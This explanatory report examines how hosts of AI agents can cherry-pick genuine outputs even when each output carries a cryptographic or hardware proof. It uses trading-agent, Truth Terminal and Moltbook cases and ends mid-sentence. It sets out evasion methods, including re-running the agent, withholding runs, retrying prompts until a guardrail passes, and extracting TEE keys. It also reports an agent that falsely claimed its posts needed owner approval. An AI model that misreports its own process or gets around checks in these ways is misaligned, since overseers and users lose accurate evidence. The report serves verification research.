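# Selective disclosure of AI agent outputs by the host, and why proofs of single outputs do not prevent it

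## How can a host choose which agent outputs other people see?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, using outside tools such as a web search, a database or a payment service. The agent's host is the party that controls the machines it runs on and the channel through which its outputs reach other people. Selective disclosure is the host's choice of which genuine outputs to reveal and which to withhold. This is usually called cherry-picking when the choice favours the host.

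Cryptographers and chip makers have built ways to show an outsider that a particular output came from a particular agent. This evidence, called an output proof, shows that an output is genuine, but not that the host has disclosed every output. A host with a hundred genuine results can prove the five it prefers and never mention the other ninety-five.

### Agents, runs and traces

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, describes an agent as a system that takes in inputs, plans, keeps a memory, acts through tools and coordinates with other agents, with little or no human intervention between steps. A simpler description from *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) is enough to understand what a host can do. In that description, an agent is a model and the set of tools it may use, joined by a loop. The model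 receives a transcript of its instructions and everything that has happened so far. It writes some text and may request one or more tool calls. The surrounding code makes those calls, adds the results to the transcript and sends the longer transcript back to the model. The loop repeats until the agent finishes or somebody stops it.

A run is one execution of this kind, from the starting input to the end, even if somebody stopped it early. Its execution trace is the ordered list of the agent's outputs, its tool calls and their results. If an agent looks up a price, reads a forecast and then recommends a purchase, the trace contains two tool calls, their results and whatever the model wrote.

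Grigor and colleagues treat the model as probabilistic, so the same transcript can lead to different outputs. Tools add more variation because prices and search results change by the minute. Two runs of the same agent can therefore end in opposite recommendations, both genuine. Without this variation, a host would have much less to choose from.

### What the host controls

How much a host can read or alter depends on the set-up. Forough and colleagues explain that if the model itself runs on a cloud company's machines, an operator with access below the operating system can read the agent's conversations and change tool results before they reach the model. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can prevent much of this. It is a hardware-protected area that runs code out of the machine owner's reach and signs statements about what ran.

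Many hosts run only the code that assembles prompts and connects tools, and their agents call a model over the internet from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Grigor and colleagues concentrate on this arrangement and assume that the model company and the tool providers behave correctly. Even then, the host decides when a run starts, what goes into it, how many runs there are and what happens to each output, which is enough control for selective disclosure.

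The verifier can be anyone outside the host who wants to check a claim about the agent, such as a user, auditor, buyer or regulator. Grigor and colleagues assume that the verifier follows the checking procedure honestly but may also try to learn secrets, such as the host's passwords for paid services or its proprietary prompts. A host therefore has legitimate reasons to hide some things, so a refusal to disclose is not by itself evidence of bad faith.

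Grigor and colleagues define a threat model, the list of powers that a security design assumes an attacker has. Their attacker is the host, which is fully malicious but cannot break standard cryptography. It can replace the model, tamper with inputs, fabricate or suppress outputs, or disclose results selectively. It can also see outputs before anyone else does, and delay or reorder them.

Output proofs address only some of these powers. They exist to catch a host that passes off something the declared agent did not produce, either by swapping in a cheaper model or by typing the answer itself. When a host only suppresses or selects outputs, every output it publishes is still genuine. Grigor and colleagues say their guarantees apply only to results that the host eventually delivers, and they list the host's power to bias which outputs come out among the problems they leave to future work.

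### A trading agent and its record

Grigor and colleagues built a working example, a trading agent called VeriTrade. It fetches cryptocurrency prices from the data service CoinGecko and a measure of market sentiment from the prediction market Polymarket, passes both to Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, and carries out the resulting trades on the exchange CoW Swap. The host submits a trace and its proofs with each trade, so anyone can check that the decision came from the declared agent.

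Suppose that a host runs an agent like this one, publishes a record of proved decisions and invites investors to judge the agent by it. Nobody has accused VeriTrade's developers of selection; the example is useful because everything in such a record would pass inspection. Producing one proved decision took VeriTrade 5.8 seconds on average. At that speed a host could collect about 600 proved decisions in an hour, one after another, and publish whichever it liked. The host has at least seven ways to go about it:

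- It can withhold a run. The agent recommends a purchase that turns out badly, and the decision never enters the published record.
- It can run the agent again until a result suits. If the first run recommends selling and the host would rather buy, the fourth or the tenth may recommend buying.
- It can run many copies and show one. Twenty identical agents trade through twenty accounts for three months, and investors see the account that did best.
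- It can stop a run early. When the model starts to argue against a trade the host wants, the host ends the run and, if anyone ever asks, puts the gap down to a technical fault.
- It can show part of a trace. Investors see the price data and the recommendation, but not the step in between where the model listed its doubts.
- It can delay release. A decision from Monday comes out on Friday, when the host already knows which way the price went.
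- It can present an old result as new. A cautious recommendation from March reappears in June with its proof still valid, a weakness that Grigor and colleagues acknowledge in their own design.

Some of these methods work before the outcome is known and others work after. A host that re-runs the agent before a trade makes its own preference look like the agent's judgement. Choosing among accounts after three months doesn't change any agent's judgement, but it makes luck look like skill. Trading on a public exchange helps a little, because everyone can see the trades and the host cannot erase them. But a decision that the host discards never reaches the exchange, and outsiders cannot easily connect nineteen losing accounts with the winning one.

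Most items on the list also have innocent uses, and the published outputs look the same whether the use is innocent or not. Engineers restart crashed jobs, companies test several versions of a product before releasing one, and a fund may delay publishing its trades so that competitors cannot copy them.

### Integrity, record completeness and two ambiguous terms

Integrity means that nobody has altered a record's entries since the host recorded them. Record completeness means that the record contains every event in a stated scope, which specifies the agents, versions, channels and period that the claim covers. The trading agent's record can have integrity and still leave out nineteen accounts. A host can also record every event and later edit some of the entries, so that the record is complete but lacks integrity.

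When Grigor and colleagues call their scheme complete, they mean that a verifier will always accept the proof of an honestly produced output. This is the usual meaning of "completeness" in cryptography, called here proof-system completeness. It protects an honest host from wrongful rejection, but it does not show whether any runs are missing. The host of the trading agent could prove any one of its 600 decisions, and the scheme would be complete in this sense even if the host published only one.

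*VET Your Agent* uses "selective disclosure" in two senses. In the threat model, it is something a malicious host does to a verifier, also called "cherry-picking". In the passages on privacy, it is a technique that lets a host prove one part of a trace while hiding another, such as a password. This report uses "selective disclosure" only in the first sense and calls the second "redaction".

Redacting part of a run and withholding a whole run can overlap in practice, because a host might redact the model's doubts as easily as a password. Still, a verifier who receives a redacted trace knows that the run took place and can ask what was hidden. They can't ask about a run the host withheld entirely, because they don't know it happened.

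### Documented cases

Grigor and colleagues write in their introduction that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and that others allegedly manipulated outputs to advertise tokens or authorise salary payouts. The evidence they cite is thin. The impersonation claim concerns an agent called Raiba and rests on a 2024 post on X about messages in the agent's logging system. No established outlet appears to have confirmed it, so it is best treated as an allegation. If true, it would be a case of forged outputs, which proofs are meant to prevent. The manipulation claim rests on two more posts, a general discussion of how owners and attackers might manipulate agents and an exchange between the investor Marc Andreessen and an agent called Truth Terminal about a grant. Much better sources exist for Truth Terminal's history.

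Truth Terminal was a fine-tuned version of the open model Llama 70b that posted on X under its own name in 2024. It became famous that October, when a cryptocurrency inspired by its posts rose in price until the tokens people had sent to the agent were worth more than a million dollars. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) reports that its developer, Andy Ayrey, said the agent was free to post whatever it wanted, but that he filtered out racist posts and chose which posts it would reply to. Ayrey had already acknowledged the filtering in July 2024, when Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, records him saying "there's no unsupervised posting yet".

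Ayrey gave more detail in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation: "I select branches on this, find the salient parts and create completions." The model offered several continuations of a text, Ayrey picked one, and the model continued from there. This is a strong form of selection because, although the model wrote the words, each of Ayrey's choices also shaped what it wrote next.

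None of these sources shows Ayrey writing the posts, and Ayrey openly chose among them. But money was at stake, and by Lazar's account Ayrey reported holding 1.25 million of the tokens, then worth over $800,000. The price had once plunged because somebody took a spelling mistake as a sign that Truth Terminal was not really an AI, so traders evidently cared whether the posts were genuine. Lazar mentions no comparable fall over the filtering, which had been public since July.

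Nous Research, a company that builds open models, made a related point about Truth Terminal in *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*. It argues that an agent cannot prove its autonomy while a person copies its responses and posts them by hand, however faithfully. Ayrey may have passed on nearly everything or very little, and followers had to take Ayrey's word for how much.

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents only that opened in January 2026, is a better-documented case of impersonation. Agents post there by running commands on their owners' computers, and nothing stops a person from typing the same commands, according to Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*. In its first days, the forum also had a security hole that let humans post directly as any agent, according to an investigation by the news site 404 Media cited in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). Li also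 cites the researcher Harlan Stewart, who found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the forum.

Li tried to measure how much of the activity came from people. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent acting without human prompting should post fairly regularly. For the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classified the 15.3% of accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a ratio above 1.0 as human-influenced. The rest fell in between.

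Those percentages call for some caution because technical trouble can also make an agent's timing irregular, and Li found no relation between irregular timing and the promotional or otherwise suspicious content that one might expect from human operators. More importantly for selection, the method does not distinguish between the things a person might have done. An eleven-hour gap could mean that the owner wrote the next post, told the agent to write it, or threw away two drafts first.

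Owners also influence their agents by configuring them, which is neither forgery nor selection. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the configuration files in which Moltbook users set out an agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules. If the owner declares those files, they are part of the agent.

According to *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026), Moltbook does not record whether users drafted or edited their agents' posts. Such records would help to tell these kinds of influence apart. The researchers interviewed eleven owners and asked them to pass some questions on to their agents. One agent, which wrote about financial markets, replied that "most of what I draft never posts" because fixed rules in its code discard any draft that breaks its owner's requirements. If the reply is accurate, software selects which drafts are posted, probably for the harmless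 purpose of maintaining quality, and readers of the forum would see no sign that other drafts had been discarded.

An agent's account of whether its owner approves its posts may not be accurate. Another agent in the same study said it could not post a reply without its owner's approval. The owner told the researchers that no such step existed and that the agent posted automatically every three hours.

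## What does a proof of a single output establish?

An output proof links one output to one declared agent, which an ordinary digital signature does not do. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs an agent signs a hash of every output it releases. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes even slightly. In a later dispute, the signature shows which company released the output, but not how the company obtained it. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) explains that an agent with a valid signing key can run any model internally and sign the result, and every check on the signature still passes.

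Output proofs close this gap with evidence about the computation, or about the exchange with the company that ran it. The four main kinds are attestation by trusted hardware, cryptographic proofs, notarised web sessions and re-execution.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan et al., 2026) describes how a TEE proves an output by attestation. The hardware first computes a hash of the program it has loaded, called the measurement. The program takes an input *x*, produces a response *r* and requests a signed document containing the measurement and a hash of *x* and *r* together. The verifier recomputes the measurement from the program's public source code and the other hash from the input and response they can see. If both values match and the signature traces back to the hardware maker or cloud company, the declared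 program produced *r* from *x*.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) also includes a freshness check. The attestation must contain a nonce, a random number chosen each time, so that nobody can present an old attestation as new.

Attestation slows large models only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. NVIDIA's recent hardware extends the protected area from the main processor to the GPUs on which large models run, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the programming interfaces of Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI offered attested runs of a model.

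An attestation also identifies a program without showing that the program is trustworthy. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that a measurement is reassuring only if it matches audited source code that others can rebuild. Makers design TEEs to withstand hostile software but exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. According to *πCreds* (2026), researchers have shown that attackers with physical access can extract the signing keys in practice, which makes the attestations worthless. This weakness matters when the suspect is the host, who may have the machine in its own building.

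### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, describe the usual procedure. The host translates the model's computation into a large system of equations, which amount to

$$f_\theta(x) - \hat{y} = 0$$

where $x$ is the input, $\hat{y}$ is the output and $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. The verifier knows the input and output. The parameters are the host's secret, or "witness". The proof convinces the verifier that the host knows parameters that satisfy the equations, without revealing them. To stop the host from using whatever parameters happen to fit, the verifier also needs a commitment to the model, a short value published in advance that fixes the parameters.

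Until recently, these proofs were too slow to be practical for language models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds for each token (a word or part of a word) from Llama-2-7B. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B, a model more than four times as large, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. That comes to about 0.02 seconds per token and 6.4 cents for the whole sequence, although proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. *Sable* also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that handles the much larger Llama 4 Maverick at about 111 tokens per second, though by default each proof confirms only the token that follows a 1,024-token window.

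Sable works on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic gives slightly different results on different machines. On a standard text collection, the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, so the proof is meaningful only if the host serves the converted model. Sable's proofs also leak a little information, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's parameters. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, keeps the parameters hidden no matter how many proofs the host issues.

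Some researchers accept a weaker guarantee in return for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the host commits to every intermediate value in the computation, and the verifier checks a few random paths from the output back to the input. This takes the host milliseconds. In the paper's experiments, the check always exposed a host that had used a very different model, but it doesn't confirm that every step was right. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run of another sampling method on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

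### Notarised web sessions and re-execution

When an agent calls a model over the internet, the host doesn't run the model, so it cannot attest to it. The host receives the reply over an encrypted connection and could edit its copy before showing it to anyone. A web proof prevents this by adding a third party, the notary, to the connection. Grigor and colleagues use a protocol called TLSNotary, in which the host and the notary set up the encrypted session jointly and neither can complete it alone. The notary never sees the readable text, but at the end it signs a commitment to the transcript. The host can then redact its password and show the transcript to a verifier, who can confirm that the rest matches what the notary signed.

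This works only if the notary is honest, so Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting the role among several organisations or running the notary inside a TEE. A simpler alternative is a TEE proxy, a protected program that relays the request and signs the response. It handles all data unencrypted, including passwords, so they recommend it mainly for public data such as prices.

The remaining method is to have other parties repeat the computation. A committee can run the same program and accept the majority's answer. Anchuri and colleagues describe a version with two servers, at least one of which must be honest. If the servers disagree, they compare intermediate results to find the step where their results diverge, and the verifier checks only that step. Re-execution requires a computation that gives the same result every time, which makes it awkward for an agent that looks up changing prices.

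| Method | What a valid proof shows | What the verifier has to trust | Cost compared with an unproved call |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE running the model | The declared program produced this output | Hardware maker and the program | 1 to 1.3 times |
| TEE proxy | The named service sent this reply | Hardware maker, proxy program and service | About the same |
| Cryptographic proof | The committed model gives this output for this input | Standard cryptography | 41 to 50 times |
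| Web proof | The named service sent this reply | Notary and service | 2 to 5 times |
| Re-execution by a committee | Most members got this result | An honest majority | One full run per member |

The figure for cryptographic proofs comes from Solberg. The others are estimates by Grigor and colleagues, who in 2025 still put cryptographic proofs at 100 to 10,000 times.

### Proofs for a whole agent

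A trading agent such as VeriTrade uses a model and several data services, and one proof method rarely suits all of them. Grigor and colleagues therefore built a framework that combines proofs about the parts into a proof about the agent.

An Agent Identity Document lists the agent's components and what a verifier needs to check each one. VeriTrade's document lists Claude Haiku 4.5, the web address of Anthropic's service and the notary's public key. It also gives the address of the market data service and the public key of a TEE proxy. The hash of the whole document serves as the agent's identity, so a host that changes the model or a tool creates a different agent.

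The framework then defines which outputs count as authentic. For an agent $A$, the set of authentic outputs is

$$L_A = \{\, m : \text{there exists a valid execution trace } \tau \text{ of } A \text{ that contains } m \,\}$$

The message $m$ can be text the model wrote or an input it sent to a tool. Tool inputs matter because a trading agent's most important output, for example, may be an order to an exchange. Grigor and colleagues add in a footnote that $m$ has to come from an actual run, so a plausible trace written afterwards does not count.

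Soundness is the property that a host cannot pass off anything outside this set. If a malicious host produces a message $m$ and a proof $\pi$ in a realistic amount of computing time, then

$$\Pr[\, m \notin L_A \ \text{and}\ \mathrm{Verify}(m, \pi) = 1 \,] \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

where $\mathrm{Verify} = 1$ means that the verifier accepts. The right-hand side is a number that becomes vanishingly small as the security parameter $\lambda$, which can be thought of as the length of the cryptographic keys, increases.

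A composition theorem shows that if the proof method for every component is sound and has proof-system completeness, the combined scheme has both properties too. The verifier checks each component's proof and checks that the components fit together, for example that the price the model received is the price the data service returned. If an inauthentic output passed these checks, at least one component's proof would have to be a forgery, which the soundness of that component's proof method makes extremely unlikely. Because a trace has a limited number of steps, the total probability of a forgery is also small.

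Under the theorem, the combined scheme is secure only against attackers that every component can withstand. If a host extracted the key of VeriTrade's TEE proxy, it could feed the model a false price. The model would base its decision on that price, the notary would sign the exchange, and the decision would pass every check.

The scheme is practical for an agent that acts every few minutes or hours. In most of the tests by Grigor and colleagues, web proofs took less than three times as long as direct calls. With a web proof, a short first message to Claude Haiku 4.5 took 2.46 seconds instead of 1.80, and the 32nd message took 6.61 seconds because each request resends the whole conversation. The slowdown was greatest for a small, fast model from Mistral, which took nearly eight times as long as usual. In 20 runs of VeriTrade with each method, the average decision took 5.80 seconds with web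 proofs and 4.20 with a TEE proxy, but Grigor and colleagues chose web proofs to protect the agent's prompts and passwords.

For comparison, they cite about 15 seconds per token for a cryptographic proof on a network with only 61,000 parameters. Solberg's later result is more than 600 times faster per token, on a model about half a million times larger.

### Why selection survives

All this makes forgery hard, but it does not stop the host from choosing which messages to disclose. Under the definition of $L_A$, a message is authentic if there exists a valid trace that contains it, regardless of how many other valid traces the host has or what they contain. The verifier likewise takes only the identity document, one message and one proof as input, so it does not take into account any messages that the host kept back.

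Suppose a host runs its agent $N$ times and obtains $N$ valid pairs of output and proof, $(m_1, \pi_1)$ to $(m_N, \pi_N)$. The verifier checks each pair separately, so the host can publish any subset and every check will pass. If twelve of twenty runs recommend selling and eight recommend buying, the host can publish only the eight, and the agent will appear to recommend buying every time.

Better cryptography would not change this. Even if forgery were impossible, the eight recommendations to buy would still belong to $L_A$, so the verifier would accept them by the completeness of the proof system.

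The same limit applies outside this framework. Peng and colleagues' formal definition of cryptographic proofs is also a "there exists" statement, in their case about a witness that satisfies the equations. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) states that its attestation of a model's output means that the committed model produced this output from the committed inputs. In Liu and Yu's system, the software signs outputs as it releases them, so an output that never leaves the machine has no signature whose absence others could notice.

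Some designs narrow the host's choices. In Sable, the random numbers that decide between likely words come from a nonce the client supplies, so running the same prompt again gives the same answer. The proof also covers the rule for when a reply ends, so the host cannot cut a reply short. FlashProve, by contrast, would accept the truncated text as a shorter reply. But both of Sable's protections cover only one reply to one prompt, and the host of an agent usually writes the prompts, so it can reword one slightly and try again. A host compiling a record for investors may also be the client, in which case it picks the nonce too.

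Grigor and colleagues' guarantees do not cover suppression or delay, but they suggest countering the replay of old proofs with timestamps or values from a randomness beacon, a public service that issues unpredictable numbers at regular intervals. A beacon value in a trace would show that the run happened after a certain moment, but the host could still have made fifty other runs after that moment.

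Grigor and colleagues ultimately want "host-independent autonomy", under which verifiers could authenticate everything they see and the host could not significantly influence the agent's decisions by covert means, including suppression. They call this goal aspirational and write that their framework does not achieve it.

Other designers have started to treat record completeness as a separate claim. *Proof of Execution* (2026) lists it as a deployment assumption, separate from the cryptographic ones. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) recommends that software mark an exported record as incomplete when it cannot determine whether the record is complete.

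### A proof that a safety filter ran

Jin and colleagues applied attestation to a narrower problem, a developer who advertises a safety filter but doesn't run it. Their system puts an open-source guardrail (a program that screens an agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs) inside a TEE, as part of a larger program that all the agent's traffic must pass through. The hardware measures the larger program before the developer loads the agent, which can stay secret. Users compare the measurement with the public code and learn that the guardrail was in place when the agent produced its response.

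In a test of the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, responses took 34% longer on average. The machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the small server a developer could otherwise use to run the agent.

Verification also caught three simulated attacks in every attempt: changing a line of the guardrail's code (10 out of 10), altering the attestation (100 out of 100) and altering the response (100 out of 100). Withholding a response was not among the attacks, and these checks could not have caught it, because each check looks for a mismatch between two things that should agree, and withholding a response creates none.

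Jin and colleagues warn against treating their proof as a proof of safety, because guardrails make mistakes and developers can deliberately get around them. One of the guardrails they tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content. Selective disclosure makes deliberate evasion easier. A developer who wants to publish misleading financial advice can privately try different wordings until the guardrail allows one, then release that response with a valid proof. Users would never learn about the blocked attempts.

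According to the appendix, the attestation in the Telegram chatbot version covers the agent's response but not the user's question. Someone in the conversation can see the question, but an outsider who receives the proof later can't tell which question the agent was answering.

### Proved benchmark scores

A benchmark score summarises hundreds or thousands of outputs. If a proof of the score covers every question in a declared set, the model's owner cannot drop the questions that the model got wrong. But the score is itself a single output, and the owner can still choose which score to publish.

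South, Camuto and colleagues gave an early demonstration with cryptographic proofs in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). The model's owner proves its answer to each test question, and every proof includes a hash of the model's parameters, so a verifier can confirm that the same model gave all the answers. The method was slow, taking 2,781 seconds for a single proof for a language model with 250,000 parameters. South and colleagues write that the public learns that a model "exists" that achieves the stated score.

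South and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could train a model specifically to do well on the benchmark. Their threat model does not cover an owner who tests fifty models, or repeats a test that involves chance, and publishes the best result.

To save time, South and colleagues also propose that the owner can answer first and prove the answer later, only if somebody asks. A host that works this way can generate a thousand answers at normal speed, pick one and prove only that one, so the time needed for proofs does little to limit selection. They note that such a proof shows the owner has a model that can produce the answer, "not that it necessarily served it earlier".

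*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a TEE instead. The model's owner sends the encrypted model to a newly started enclave, the TEE's protected area, and an auditor sends the encrypted test questions and the code that marks the answers. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. It then publishes the statement in a public log, where users can look it up before they rely on the model.

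The auditor has to supply the test again for each run, so an auditor who keeps count will know how often the audit ran. The public will not know, because the score reaches the log only after the test is over, and the protocol does not require a score to follow once the enclave has started. The attestation that the enclave publishes at startup identifies its own software and key, not the model it is about to test. Schnabl and colleagues exclude denial-of-service attacks, in which somebody blocks the system from working, and do not discuss repeated audits.

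They gave 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to the same compressed model in three set-ups, one of them inside an enclave. It scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%, and they attributed the differences to the random choice of words. If an owner could repeat the attested audit and publish only the best result, the log would contain a validly signed score that was a few points higher by chance. Fixing the random numbers in the test code would help, but the owner could then retrain the model slightly and request another audit under a new hash.

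### Claims that one genuine output can settle

Whether selection matters depends on what the host claims. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true needs one correct proof, and any number of undisclosed failed attempts does not weaken it. An output proof adds only that this particular agent found the mathematical proof.

Claims that a capability exists work in much the same way. If a regulator asks whether an agent can break into a certain kind of server, one genuine run in which it does so answers the question. The task must be hard enough to rule out luck. One right answer to a four-option question is weak evidence of ability, and it is no evidence if the agent tried the question many times.

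A proof of a single output can also establish that a violation occurred. If an agent sends a customer somebody else's medical record and the customer holds a valid proof of that message, the host cannot dismiss the message as fake. Schnabl and colleagues mention a similar use, in which a user shows a regulator an attested response that exposes a weakness in the audit. Output proofs can therefore serve as evidence against a host, provided the damaging output reached somebody with a reason to reveal it.

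Proofs of single outputs cannot establish how often something happens. Proofs of five profitable trades show that the agent made money at least five times. They do not show how many trades lost money, so they cannot support a claim about the agent's success rate or average return. Outputs chosen by the host, however many there are, also cannot show that an agent always follows its instructions or never reveals a password, although one genuine counterexample would disprove either claim.

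The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse. "This agent can manage a portfolio" could mean that the agent has done so successfully once, which a proof of one run might support, but most investors would take it to mean that the agent does so reliably.

A verifier can learn more from proofs of single outputs when they know how many outputs there should be. A customer who sends an agent 100 requests and requires a proof with every reply can check that the guardrail was in place for all 100 replies, because they know what they sent and would notice a missing reply. Even then, the host may have run the agent several times for each request and sent only the reply it preferred.

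## How misleading can a selection of genuine outputs be?

How much a host can mislead people with genuine outputs depends mainly on how often the agent produces what the host wants and how many times the host can run it. When each run costs little money, a host can make an outcome that almost never happens look like the agent's normal behaviour.

### Finding a favourable result

Suppose that each run of an agent has the same probability $p$ of a favourable result, whatever happened in the other runs. One run fails to produce such a result with probability $1-p$, and $N$ runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The host's chance of getting at least one favourable result is therefore

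$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If the probability $p$ that a run produces the result the host wants is 1%, 299 runs give the host a 95% chance of getting it at least once. The trading agent VeriTrade could complete 299 runs in about 29 minutes. For small $p$, a 95% chance takes roughly $3/p$ runs, so a one-in-a-thousand result takes about 3,000.

If each run gives a favourable result with probability $p$, a host needs $k/p$ runs on average to collect $k$ favourable results. Collecting twenty decisions of a kind that VeriTrade makes 1% of the time would take 2,000 runs, or a little over three hours. An investor who saw only those twenty would think the agent almost always decides that way.

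Misleading people with selected results is much harder for the host if it must keep or discard them in large blocks. Suppose half of an agent's trades make money. A host that can pick individual trades needs about forty to show twenty winners. If it must show the full history of an account with twenty trades, the chance that all twenty make money is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. The host would need about 727,000 such accounts for an even chance of finding one with no losing trades.

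The formula assumes that runs are independent, so it overstates the host's chances with an agent that gives nearly the same answer every time. Selection can exaggerate how often an agent gives a particular output, but if $p$ is zero, no number of runs will produce that output.

### Picking the best score

Many claims about agents rest on scores, such as a percentage of tasks solved or a return on investment. If scores vary from run to run according to a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ scores is on average

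$$\mu + c_N\,\sigma, \qquad c_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The multiplier $c_N$ is about 0.56 for two runs, 1.5 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred. It rises slowly after that, to 3.2 for a thousand.

If an agent has an even chance of solving any task it attempts, its scores on a test of 100 tasks have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of ten attempts at the whole test will average about 58%, and the best of a hundred about 63%, though the agent's ability is the same in every attempt. Picking the best attempt raises the score less on a longer test. With 10,000 tasks, the standard deviation falls to half a percentage point, and the best of a hundred attempts averages only 51.3%.

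The upward bias does not depend on the normal distribution. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, prove it for any distribution with a finite mean. If $F(x)$ is the probability that one score is at most $x$, the probability that all $N$ scores are at most $x$ is $F(x)^N$. The average gain from picking the best is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-F(x)^N\right)dx$$

Raising $F(x)$ to a higher power makes it smaller wherever it lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the integral is positive and the host can gain from any variation.

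A related formula limits how far selection can move an agent's outputs as a whole. Suppose the host runs the agent $N$ times, ranks the outputs by its own preference and releases the top one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, compares the released outputs with ordinary ones. It is at most

$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

with natural logarithms. To see why, give each output a rank $u$ between 0 and 1 for its place in the host's order of preference. Ordinary outputs are spread evenly over this range, while the best of $N$ has the density $Nu^{N-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over released outputs, which is $\log N+(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. The average of $\log u$ for the best of $N$ is $-1/N$, and this gives the formula. Ties between outputs can only make the divergence smaller.

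The bound on the divergence is 1.40 for ten runs and 3.62 for a hundred. At a hundred runs, a typical released output is about 37 times more likely under selection than without it. Going from ten runs to a hundred adds only about 2.2 to the bound, but even a modest divergence can allow a large distortion. For example, a host that picks from a hundred runs can release an outcome 63% of the time when it occurs in only 1% of runs.

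### What twenty passes are worth

A verifier wants to know whether an agent is safe. A safe agent passes a check 99% of the time, and an unsafe one passes it 60% of the time. The host shows proofs of twenty passes.

By Bayes' rule, the verifier should multiply the odds they gave to "safe" beforehand by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing this evidence from a safe agent divided by the probability of seeing it from an unsafe one. If the host ran the agent exactly twenty times and disclosed everything, the ratio is

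$$\frac{0.99^{20}}{0.60^{20}}=\left(\frac{0.99}{0.60}\right)^{20}\approx 22{,}000$$

A verifier who began with even odds should now be more than 99.99% sure that the agent is safe.

Now suppose that the host ran the agent forty times and picked twenty passes. The verifier has learned only that at least twenty of the forty runs passed. A safe agent is virtually certain to manage that. An unsafe agent passes 24 times out of forty on average, and its chance of reaching twenty is

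$$\sum_{k=20}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{40-k}\approx 0.926$$

The likelihood ratio is $1/0.926$, or about 1.08. Someone who began with even odds that the agent is safe should now be only 52% sure of it. Yet the twenty outputs and their proofs could be identical in the two cases.

| Runs the host made | Chance that a safe agent supplies twenty passes | Chance that an unsafe agent does | Odds in favour of "safe" |
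|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 0.004% | 22,000 to 1 |
| 21 | 98% | 0.03% | 3,000 to 1 |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 2.9% | 34 to 1 |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 29% | 3.4 to 1 |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 93% | 1.08 to 1 |

The first few extra runs weaken the evidence considerably. A single run that the host was free to leave out cuts the odds by a factor of more than seven.

A verifier who knows $N$ can work out the right odds, provided they also know how the host chose which outputs to show. The odds in the table apply to a host that shows exactly twenty passes, however many more it has. If the host would instead have shown every pass, twenty passes from forty runs mean that the other twenty failed, and the evidence favours "unsafe" by more than $10^{27}$ to 1.

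A verifier who does not know $N$ may be able to estimate an upper limit from the cost and time each run takes. An unsafe agent needs 33 runs on average to collect twenty passes, so the limit has to be well below 33 to be of much use. A limit of 25 runs leaves odds of at least 34 to 1. But agents are cheap to run. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) puts the cost of having an agent carry out and report a statistical study at about $1.68, and the time at 15 minutes. Forty such studies would cost about $67. The verifier can estimate a more useful limit when each run needs a laboratory experiment or three months of trading, though even then a host can save time by running many copies at once.

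With no ceiling, the verifier has to average over the possibilities. Suppose they are 99% confident that the host made exactly twenty runs and give a 1% chance to forty. The ratio becomes

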